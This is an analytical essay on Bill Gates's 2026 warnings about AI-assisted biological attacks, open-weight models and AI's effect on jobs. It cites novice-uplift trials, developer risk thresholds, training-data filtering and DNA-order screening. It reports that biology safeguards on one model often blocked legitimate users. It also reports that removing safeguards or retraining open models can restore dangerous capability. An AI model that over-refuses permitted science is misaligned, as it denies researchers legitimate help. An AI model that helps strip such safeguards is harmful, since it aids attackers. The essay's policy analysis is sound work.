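Attacks could still conceivably kill an average of 27 million people, the break-even point in the example, if one in ten killed 250 million and the other nine killed 2 million each. But if Gates counts the worst attacks, he must also count the worst natural pandemics, which bring the natural average closer to 2.5 million deaths a year than to 400,000. At a 1.5 percent yearly chance of an attack, the deadliest tenth of attacks would have to kill about 1.6 billion people each to match that.

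### The comparison with his 2015 warning

Gates was right in 2015 that the world was not ready for a pandemic, but centuries of past pandemics supported that warning. No such record supports his ranking of AI-assisted attacks above natural pandemics, and his earlier warning does not show that the ranking is correct.

The 2015 talk is more useful as a list of preparations. Gates gave it after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and Fortune (2015) reported that he modelled his proposals on armies, which keep reserves and practise for wars that may never come. The World Economic Forum (2020) lists his five requests: strong health systems in poor countries, a reserve of trained medical workers, cooperation between doctors and the military, simulated outbreaks, and more research on vaccines and tests. According to *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015* (Gates, 2015), the United States had last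 simulated an outbreak in 2001.

Two years later, at the Munich Security Conference, he also warned that a terrorist could use genetic engineering to start the next epidemic. He said a fast-moving airborne pathogen, whether natural or deliberate, could kill more than 30 million people in less than a year. Gates (2017) again called for simulations, trained staff and military transport, along with laboratories near outbreaks that could handle highly infectious samples. In 2017 he treated natural and deliberate epidemics as one problem, but in the 2026 letter he ranks them.

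The world followed his advice unevenly. Vaccine research made the most progress. Governments and foundations, including his own, launched a fund for epidemic vaccines in 2017, and the first Covid vaccines were in use within a year of the outbreak. The simulations came late; his foundation co-hosted a large one in October 2019, weeks before doctors in China identified Covid. As for the medical reserve, in 2022 he was still asking for a permanent international team of about 3,000 people.

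How countries responded to Covid affected how many people died. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which uncontrolled spread would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries as actually died. But a high preparedness ranking did not guarantee a low death rate. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world in 2019. According to the figures Madhav and colleagues use, the country had 28 excess deaths per 10,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with a world average of 19. Its older population explains some of the difference, but political decisions and public trust also mattered.

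Preparing for a particular attack can also leave a country unready for other threats. After the anthrax letters, US spending on biodefence rose from about $700 million in 2001 to $4 billion in 2002. A congressional investigation found in 2021 that for a decade nearly half the budget of the national medical stockpile had gone on an anthrax vaccine, which was useless against Covid.

All five measures Gates requested in 2015 would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Once a virus is spreading, hospitals and vaccine makers have much the same job however the outbreak began, so the case for these measures hardly depends on which risk is greater. A programme that saves a tenth of the victims of any epidemic is worth having for natural pandemics alone, and it would also protect people in an attack at no extra cost.

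The ranking of the two risks matters more for measures that prevent only one kind of outbreak. Monitoring farms and wildlife for new viruses does little to stop terrorists, while police work, safeguards on AI models and checks on synthetic DNA orders do little to prevent natural outbreaks. If Gates means that the world is less prepared for an attack, his claim is most believable when applied to prevention. In early 2026, for example, US rules on checking DNA orders were still largely voluntary.

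The specialists in the 2025 survey thought such prevention could remove most of the added danger. If an AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, they estimated, the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic would be 1.25 percent. With mandatory checks on DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models, that fell to 0.4 percent, close to their original estimate. But they assumed that the most capable models would stay on their developers' servers, and the open models that worry Gates do not.

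## How much AI tools help attackers, and whether open models add to the risk

In his warning about bioterrorism, Gates assumes that AI gives attackers substantial help and that "open source" AI adds to the danger. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with other available resources, such as web search. Uplift is hard to measure, partly because a group that wants to start an epidemic needs much more than a weapon design.

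### What an attacker needs

The group must first want to spread a disease rather than use guns or bombs. It then needs scientific knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and a way to release what it has made. It fails if it lacks any one of these, so AI helps most when it supplies the one the group is least likely to have. For example, a group with a 90 percent chance of finding the knowledge it needs and a 5 percent chance of managing the laboratory work has a 4.5 percent chance of doing both. An AI that supplied all the knowledge would raise this to only 5 percent, while one that doubled the group's chance of managing the laboratory work would raise it to 9 percent.

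Chatbots mainly help attackers with knowledge and skill. They can explain published research, help plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools mainly help with knowledge. They learn from biological data and propose or predict molecules and genetic sequences, including ones that do not exist in nature. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such a model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. But those researchers were experts with a good laboratory, and a beginner who cannot make a known virus gains nothing from the design of a new one. Neither kind of AI helps much with materials or release, except in planning.

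The line between chatbots and design tools is becoming less clear. AI agents can plan, remember earlier results and operate other software, so an agent could run a design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes the risk as varying by tool. Its main concern is tools that help design organisms or plan experiments, with much less concern about those that classify data or check its quality.

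An attack can be possible at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that discussions of unconventional weapons have become fantastical. The best way to answer them is to measure what people can actually do with AI.

### Testing beginners

The first studies assessed written plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only the internet. But in a small trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic ran in May 2025, people who used the model scored 63 percent for their written plans, compared with 25 percent for people with only the internet.

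AI also helps beginners a lot with biology problems they can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners without it. Experts using only the internet also took four of the tests, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the beginners were not getting as much out of the models as they could.

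Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received no instruction in how to do the tasks, just a goal, an equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant.

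Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, such as a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ranges from AI reducing the completion rate by three-quarters to AI making it 2.6 times as high. So the trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made beginners five or ten times as likely to succeed, but it does not rule out a doubling.

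Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But other measures also suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. At keeping cells alive, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

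The participants' experience helps explain why AI did not help more. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and supplies, and a beginner may not know enough to spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how to hold an instrument. Between weeks two and eight, the participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

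The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges, so the small effect cannot be due to those filters. One of the two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies, which might have welcomed a reassuring result. But Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

Unlike the trial's participants, real attackers would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join all the steps together, including some that the trial had simplified. But they could also work as a team and take longer than eight weeks.

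Attackers might also include someone with training. The trial shows little about how much AI would help a biologist, who can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. It shows even less about the models of late 2026. Most participants' work had ended before GPT-5 became available to them in August 2025, and OpenAI and its competitors have released several generations of models since.

### What developers conclude about newer models

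Companies have to decide how to release a new model long before anyone could finish another trial like this one. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

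In June 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating "with some uncertainty". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same rating, because the model shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

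The rating also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company used to describe CB-2 as helping moderately resourced teams that have expert support. The new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could greatly help a capable team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems to fit that case, so the model might have met the threshold under the old wording.

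Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. The decision about Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, other developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop such weapons. That is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, because their trial measured what beginners achieved on average, while the safeguards are meant to guard against the worst that a model might make possible.

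Gates accuses the industry of ignoring milestones, including making it easier to build a biological weapon. Anthropic's CB-1 ratings support him on known weapons. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he also said that a few people with advanced AI might be able to develop new pathogens. That is closer to CB-2, which Anthropic believes its models have not reached.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

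Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organisations doing beneficial research must apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If Anthropic published the model's parameters, everyone would in effect have Mythos.

Anthropic would also no longer see what people did with the model. In September it described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked this work although no law required it to. The same experiments can be used to develop a vaccine, so such research does not prove that the scientists wanted a weapon. But if they had used an open-weight model, nobody would have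 been able to notice the work and ask about it.

Dangerous abilities become available to everyone sooner when open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less. Epoch AI estimated the average gap at around a year in 2024 and about three months in October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* put it at less than a year. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, were still some months behind.

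Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. If open models trail closed ones by three months, a model of similar general ability would be available to download by about September 2026. If they trail by a year, it would be available around June 2027. These dates are rough because the estimates measure general ability, and a model can be weaker in biology than in programming. They still suggest that safeguards on closed models delay attackers by only months. That delay is useful if governments and laboratories use it to work on other defences.

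Many biological design tools are already public. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a review of the most capable biological design tools, which found that 23 percent had a high potential for misuse and that more than 60 percent of that group were fully open. In a separate survey of 375 biological AI models, only 3 percent had any safeguards. So Gates's phrase "open source AI tools" fits these specialised programs at least as well as it fits chatbots.

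### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer who wants to publish a model could try to prevent it from ever learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. These models learned much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data and did about as well on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the models resisted training on up to 300 million tokens of dangerous text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood.

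Filtering the training data works better than teaching a finished model to refuse, because the refusing model still has the knowledge. But a filtered model can reason about information a user gives it. A test on small models also can't show whether a more capable model might use ordinary biology to work out some of what was removed.

Filtering is harder for biological design tools because the useful data and the dangerous data are so similar. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. As intended, this made the model worse at predicting how those viruses behave, but it also made it less useful to people who study them to prevent disease. Other researchers later found in tests that further training could restore part of the lost ability.

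### The case for open models

Defenders of open models argue that critics should measure marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with textbooks, search engines and closed models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and conclude that existing studies were too weak to establish the marginal risk for biological weapons. In the same year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks rather than restrict open-weight models.

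OpenAI applied this reasoning before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and at most slightly ahead of other open models. The laboratory trial also supports defenders of open models, since even that summer's leading closed models, without their filters, helped beginners only modestly if at all.

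The weakness of the marginal approach is that its baseline rises with each release, because developers compare a new open model with existing sources that include earlier open models. If every release gave attackers 10 percent more help than the one before, no single release would look like a large step, but after ten releases attackers would have about 2.6 times as much help. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, though someone would have to decide where to set it.

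The benefits of openness are easier to see. Independent researchers can examine an open-weight model's internals and test safeguards without a company's permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere, and a small firm can adapt one instead of depending on a few large suppliers. Scientists working on vaccines and tests also avoid being blocked by mistake, which is a real problem with closed models. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that reduced by about 85 percent how often biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Until then, people who wanted to understand a laboratory result or learn some biology had often run into a safeguard meant for attackers.

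Most of these benefits don't require publishing the most powerful model as soon as it is finished. A developer could give approved researchers access first and release the weights later, once better defences exist. It could end the delay early if the danger turned out to be small, but it could not take back weights it had already released. This is a good argument for caution with models near the frontier, but a much weaker one for a model that barely improves on what people can already download.

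### Gates's two proposals

In August, Gates told GeekWire that any AI model capable of designing new molecules should be subject to mandatory monitoring. The requirement would cover both free and commercial models, and the rules would have to stop a company from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He called the idea "kind of like common sense" and complained that nobody had made a specific proposal. He also told the Times that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of such systems.

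Gates's proposal is workable for models that run on a company's servers. The company can record requests, flag the worrying ones and report them, and Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. But nobody knows how to ensure that a model stays monitored when people run it on their own machines. Taken literally, his proposal would therefore ban open-weight models that can design molecules, though he doesn't describe it that way.

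The proposal also covers a lot of useful research. AI is supposed to speed up drug discovery, one of the January letter's main reasons for optimism, by designing new molecules. A university group that now posts its design tool online for free would have to run it on a server and monitor its users, or stop sharing it. The Frontier Model Forum's distinction between riskier and safer tools would help narrow the rule. A regulator could also focus on tools trained on data about dangerous viruses.

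In his December letter to Congress, Gates instead asks lawmakers to prohibit the release of "sufficiently powerful" models in forms that allow people to remove their safeguards, Fried reported. This makes explicit a ban that the August proposal only implied, and it exempts weaker models. But its scope depends on how Congress defines "sufficiently powerful". A definition based on general ability or computing power could miss a small design tool that is poor at everything except biology. The August proposal would cover that tool because it is based on what a model can do.

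An American ban on open-weight models would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the best ones, and it could not recall the copies people already have. It might also make American users more dependent on Chinese models. Gates partly addresses this by calling for cooperation with China on biological risks, with progress by the time President Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027. China has its own reason to cooperate, because an epidemic would spread across borders. Until China cooperates, an American ban would mostly delay the spread of dangerous abilities by however long Chinese models take to catch up with American ones.

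### Checking DNA orders

Governments could also make it harder to get materials, which neither of Gates's proposals does. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA and RNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer sends. These companies can screen orders by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the customer used an American chatbot, a Chinese open-weight model or no AI at all.

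In June 2026, executives from AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a letter asking Congress to make screening of DNA orders mandatory. The DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed it (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, the signatories want the same rules for every manufacturer, because suppliers who screen voluntarily can't stop a customer from going to a careless one. They also want manufacturers to keep records that would let investigators trace an order. They describe screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available.

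AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer this measure, since it puts the legal duty on another industry, but that doesn't make them wrong. Screening delays few legitimate customers, and a mandatory rule would keep suppliers who already pay for it from being undercut by those who don't. It would also address the risk from models people have already downloaded, which a ban on future releases can't do.

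AI could make DNA screening harder, because a design tool may propose a sequence that resembles nothing on the list of known dangers. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that existing software missed some AI-designed versions of harmful proteins. They worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the updated versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening software will need regular updates as design tools improve, so a law that fixed one technical standard could soon be out of date. In September, Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American rules.

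## What cheaper work by AI does to jobs

Gates's two big worries about AI are its misuse in a biological attack and the loss of jobs from using it as intended. In the letter, as Pringle reprints it, he expects AI to let the world make far more goods and services with less labour. His example is programming, where he thinks cheaper code creates more demand but AI is already disrupting jobs.

Gates says these effects are "hard to model". A simple model can at least show what they depend on.

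### When cheaper work means fewer jobs

Suppose AI lets each worker produce A times as much as before, and the price falls in step, to 1/A of what it was. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If e stays constant, people buy A^e times as much. Since each worker makes A times as much, the number of workers needed changes by this factor:

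A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

If AI doubles output per worker (A = 2), jobs fall by 29 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, stay level at 1, and rise by 41 percent at 1.5. A larger gain in output per worker makes the fall or rise larger.

| Output per worker | Jobs if e = 0.5 | Jobs if e = 1 | Jobs if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much | −12% | no change | +14% |
| 2 times as much | −29% | no change | +41% |
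| 10 times as much | −68% | no change | +216% |

Gates writes that AI is "creating demand elasticity for code", but growing demand is not enough to save jobs. At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 41 percent more code and 29 percent of the jobs still disappear. He also cites computing, where lower costs made the market grow. That example supports him if he means that total spending on computing grew, because in this model spending changes by the same factor as jobs.

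In the model, employers pass on all their savings to customers. If they instead keep the price the same, nobody buys more, and doubling output per worker halves the number of jobs. The price also falls less where wages are only part of the cost. If wages are 60 percent of the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, doubling output per worker cuts the price by only 30 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, jobs then fall by 15 percent, rather than rising by 41 percent as they would if the price halved. Jobs stay level at an elasticity of about 1.9.

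Elasticity can also change, since people who buy a lot of newly affordable software will eventually have enough. The model also leaves out time. An employer can stop hiring this month, while finding and funding new uses for cheap software may take years. That delay could reconcile Gates's claims that cheaper code creates demand and that AI is already disrupting developers' jobs.

The model no longer holds once AI can do the whole job. If AI does half of a job's tasks at no cost, each worker can handle twice as much. If it does nine-tenths, each worker can handle ten times as much, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the number of jobs more than triples. Once AI can do the last tenth too, the number falls to zero, however much people buy. So rising employment in a partly automated occupation doesn't prove that its jobs are safe. In the August essay, Gates expects the biggest change when AI can do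 the whole job with so few errors that employers no longer need anyone to supervise it.

### Are developers twice as efficient with AI?

When Gates wrote that AI at least doubles developers' efficiency, the best-known trial had found that it slowed developers down. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had sped them up. This is a reason to distrust any estimate based on programmers' own impressions.

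METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that 30 to 50 percent of developers held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for 47 new participants, though either result could be due to chance.

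Doubling efficiency would mean taking 50 percent less time. For the ten returning developers in METR's second trial, the range extended only to 38 percent less time. METR thinks its figures probably understate the gain, because the trial is missing the tasks on which AI helps most. The results make a doubling unlikely for work the developers were willing to do with or without AI, but can't rule it out for other work.

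The strongest support for Gates comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers until April 2026, when the monthly average reached 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. The typical pull request had also become larger, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

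Part of the increase may have had causes other than AI. The study's main estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company, is that AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14 to 18 percent, though He and colleagues think these understate a gain that grows with practice. They also regard the company's gain as an upper bound, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use. Many large employers depend on old code, and adopting AI raised output by only 12 percent in projects started before 2022, a gain that could be due to chance, compared with 44 percent in newer projects.

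*Who is using AI to code* (2026), a broader study in the journal Science, found a much smaller effect. It estimates that AI was writing 29 percent of new functions in the Python programming language in the United States, but that this raised developers' output by only 3.6 percent. The study appeared in January, so it predates this year's tools.

Gates's "at least twice" was therefore too high as a general claim when he made it. By April, one company with unusually favourable conditions had reached that figure, measured by a raw count of pull requests. Models have improved a lot since then, so the true figure may be higher now.

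### Why more code did not mean equally more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to trace how much of the gain from AI coding tools remains at each stage of production. Developers who adopted all the kinds of AI tool in the study made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

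AI speeds up a software project less than it speeds up the coding, because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for users. Suppose a new version takes ten days to write and ten days to review, test and release. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole process takes 11 days instead of 20, which is about 1.8 times as fast. If the writing took no time at all, the process would still take ten days, which is twice as fast.

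Demirer and colleagues describe this bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. (Price elasticity, by contrast, measures how buyers respond to a price.) They estimate it at 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort needed later. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, output is:

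(½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1. If code rises to 2.8, matching a 180 percent increase in commits, and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

A company can ease the bottleneck by letting AI do the later steps too. At the firm with the doubling target, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and AI took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, and the share on which they left written comments fell from 39 percent to 21 percent. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but the company would take longer to discover that it had code nobody understood well enough to repair.

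The effect on jobs depends on how much useful software each developer delivers. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, there would be 29 percent fewer jobs if each developer delivered twice as much, but 12 percent fewer if each delivered 1.3 times as much. But demand for some software seems weak. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps was growing in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but they found no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. Many of the apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, for which demand could be much more elastic.

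### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide the best evidence on whether these changes have reached the job market. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. Employment had grown since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, by about 4 percent in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent overall.

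Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, so 19 percent is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

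The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings. Experienced workers also know things they learned through practice, such as how to handle a difficult client.

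Critics have blamed the fall in entry-level hiring on higher interest rates, which made technology companies cut back after 2022. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that interest rates affect hiring in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which gives the latest figures, the three economists concede that the gap shrinks once they account for education, and that exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before generative AI was common. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and they do not claim that AI caused it.

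US Census Bureau records show broadly similar trends by age and industry. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American companies that adopted AI reduced junior hiring compared with companies that did not. Companies that adopt AI may differ in other ways, so this doesn't settle the cause either. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark.

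Gates wrote in August that he was "especially worried about young people". *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes this line, then uses a national survey to test whether unemployment among recent graduates jumped in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for their first job. Their unemployment rate did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

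Both results can be true. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant, the survey that Fairlie and Wu used counts them as employed, but the payroll data show one fewer young worker in an exposed job. Such surveys also include few recent graduates, so they can miss a moderate change. On this evidence, AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, without yet leaving many more of them unemployed.

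### Layoffs and unemployment

Companies blame AI for relatively few layoffs. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction connected to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would suggest, so the direct effects of AI include new jobs. Those jobs may not last once the data centres are built.

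The count could be too high because AI is a convenient excuse for layoffs. Oxford Economics, in the note that Fortune (2026) quoted alongside Gates's letter, suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when they had hired too many people. The count could also be too low, because companies may prefer not to mention AI. More importantly, it leaves out jobs that employers never filled, which account for most of the effect in the payroll data.

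US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in October, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That change is too small to mean much in a workforce of about 160 million employees. Unemployment can stay low while hiring stalls if employers keep their staff but stop adding to it. People looking for their first job then find fewer openings, while those who already have one notice little.

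None of this contradicts Gates, who still described the effect on jobs as relatively small in his December letter to Congress. He told lawmakers that if they waited until the effect was much larger, it would be too late to act (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). The figures are evidence against the claim that mass unemployment has already arrived.

### Phone support and warehouses

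In January, Gates named phone support and warehouse work as areas where AI was "not quite there yet". By August he had in effect given them different timelines. His essay lists customer service, including by phone, among the jobs AI could affect first. He expects robots to begin competing with people in some physical jobs, such as construction and hospitality, by the end of the decade. In an interview with Axios, he said that "other than robots" the bad effects were imminent.

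The evidence supports treating them separately. Goldman already sees AI reducing employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry. AI was also helping support staff well before 2026. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of about 5,000 agents who answered customers by text chat, found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent. So Gates's "not quite there yet" was cautious for customer service in general, though phone calls are harder than text chat because the AI must respond to speech without awkward delays.

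Rising demand may also protect support workers less than programmers. Customers call because a delivery is late or a bill is wrong, and cheaper support won't make such problems much more common. Some companies might offer help where they offered none before, but demand will probably grow little as the price falls, and higher productivity would then mean fewer jobs.

Gates's phrase fits warehouses better. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but most of its robots move shelves and packages, and people still do much of the picking of individual items. A robot that could handle every item a person can would change that. According to SiliconANGLE's *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI and the future of humanity* (2026), Gates told readers in August that Americans underestimate how fast such machines are advancing because much of the development is happening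 in China. If he is right, warehouse workers have a few more years' warning than call centre staff.

### From a hedged forecast to a firm one

In January, Gates thought AI's impact on jobs would grow over the next five years. He allowed that the transition might take longer than he expected, and that cheaper goods could create demand elsewhere by making the world richer.

In August he was much firmer, writing that "many jobs will disappear forever" (quoted in HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*). In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he said he would stake his reputation on the prediction that AI "will be very bad for the job market". He now thought AI would outperform people at so much work that retraining would not be enough. His essay recalls the Great Depression, when US unemployment reached about 25 percent.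 He does not predict a similar level, but he points out that those jobs eventually came back when the economy recovered, and he does not expect the jobs lost to AI to do the same.

Gates is a little more careful in his letter to Congress, where he warns that "many jobs will disappear, some permanently". That leaves open how many of the lost jobs will come back. He has never said how many jobs he expects to go or by when, so nobody will be able to tell exactly whether the prediction he staked his reputation on came true.

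Gates's view of the job market changed more between January and August than the job market itself did. The gap for young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured was widening by only a few percentage points a year, and their study found no wider job losses. Gates changed his mind because of AI's ability, especially at programming. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, since employment figures arrive late and cannot show the effect of tools that companies have barely begun to use. But his forecast then relies on AI replacing workers about as fast as it learns to do their tasks. The studies of programmers are a reason to doubt this, because a large gain in writing code led to a much smaller gain in finished software.

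### Where would displaced workers go?

Economists have heard predictions of permanent job losses before. They usually reply that technology destroys particular jobs while people as a whole stay employed, and that this can happen in several ways.

Demand for the cheaper product may grow enough to save the jobs. In *Automation and jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen reports that machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers grew. Most people had owned few clothes and bought far more as cloth became cheaper. In the 20th century they had enough clothes, and further automation reduced employment. In the model's terms, elasticity started above 1 and later fell below it. Software may follow the same course, but nobody knows how close people are to having enough of it.

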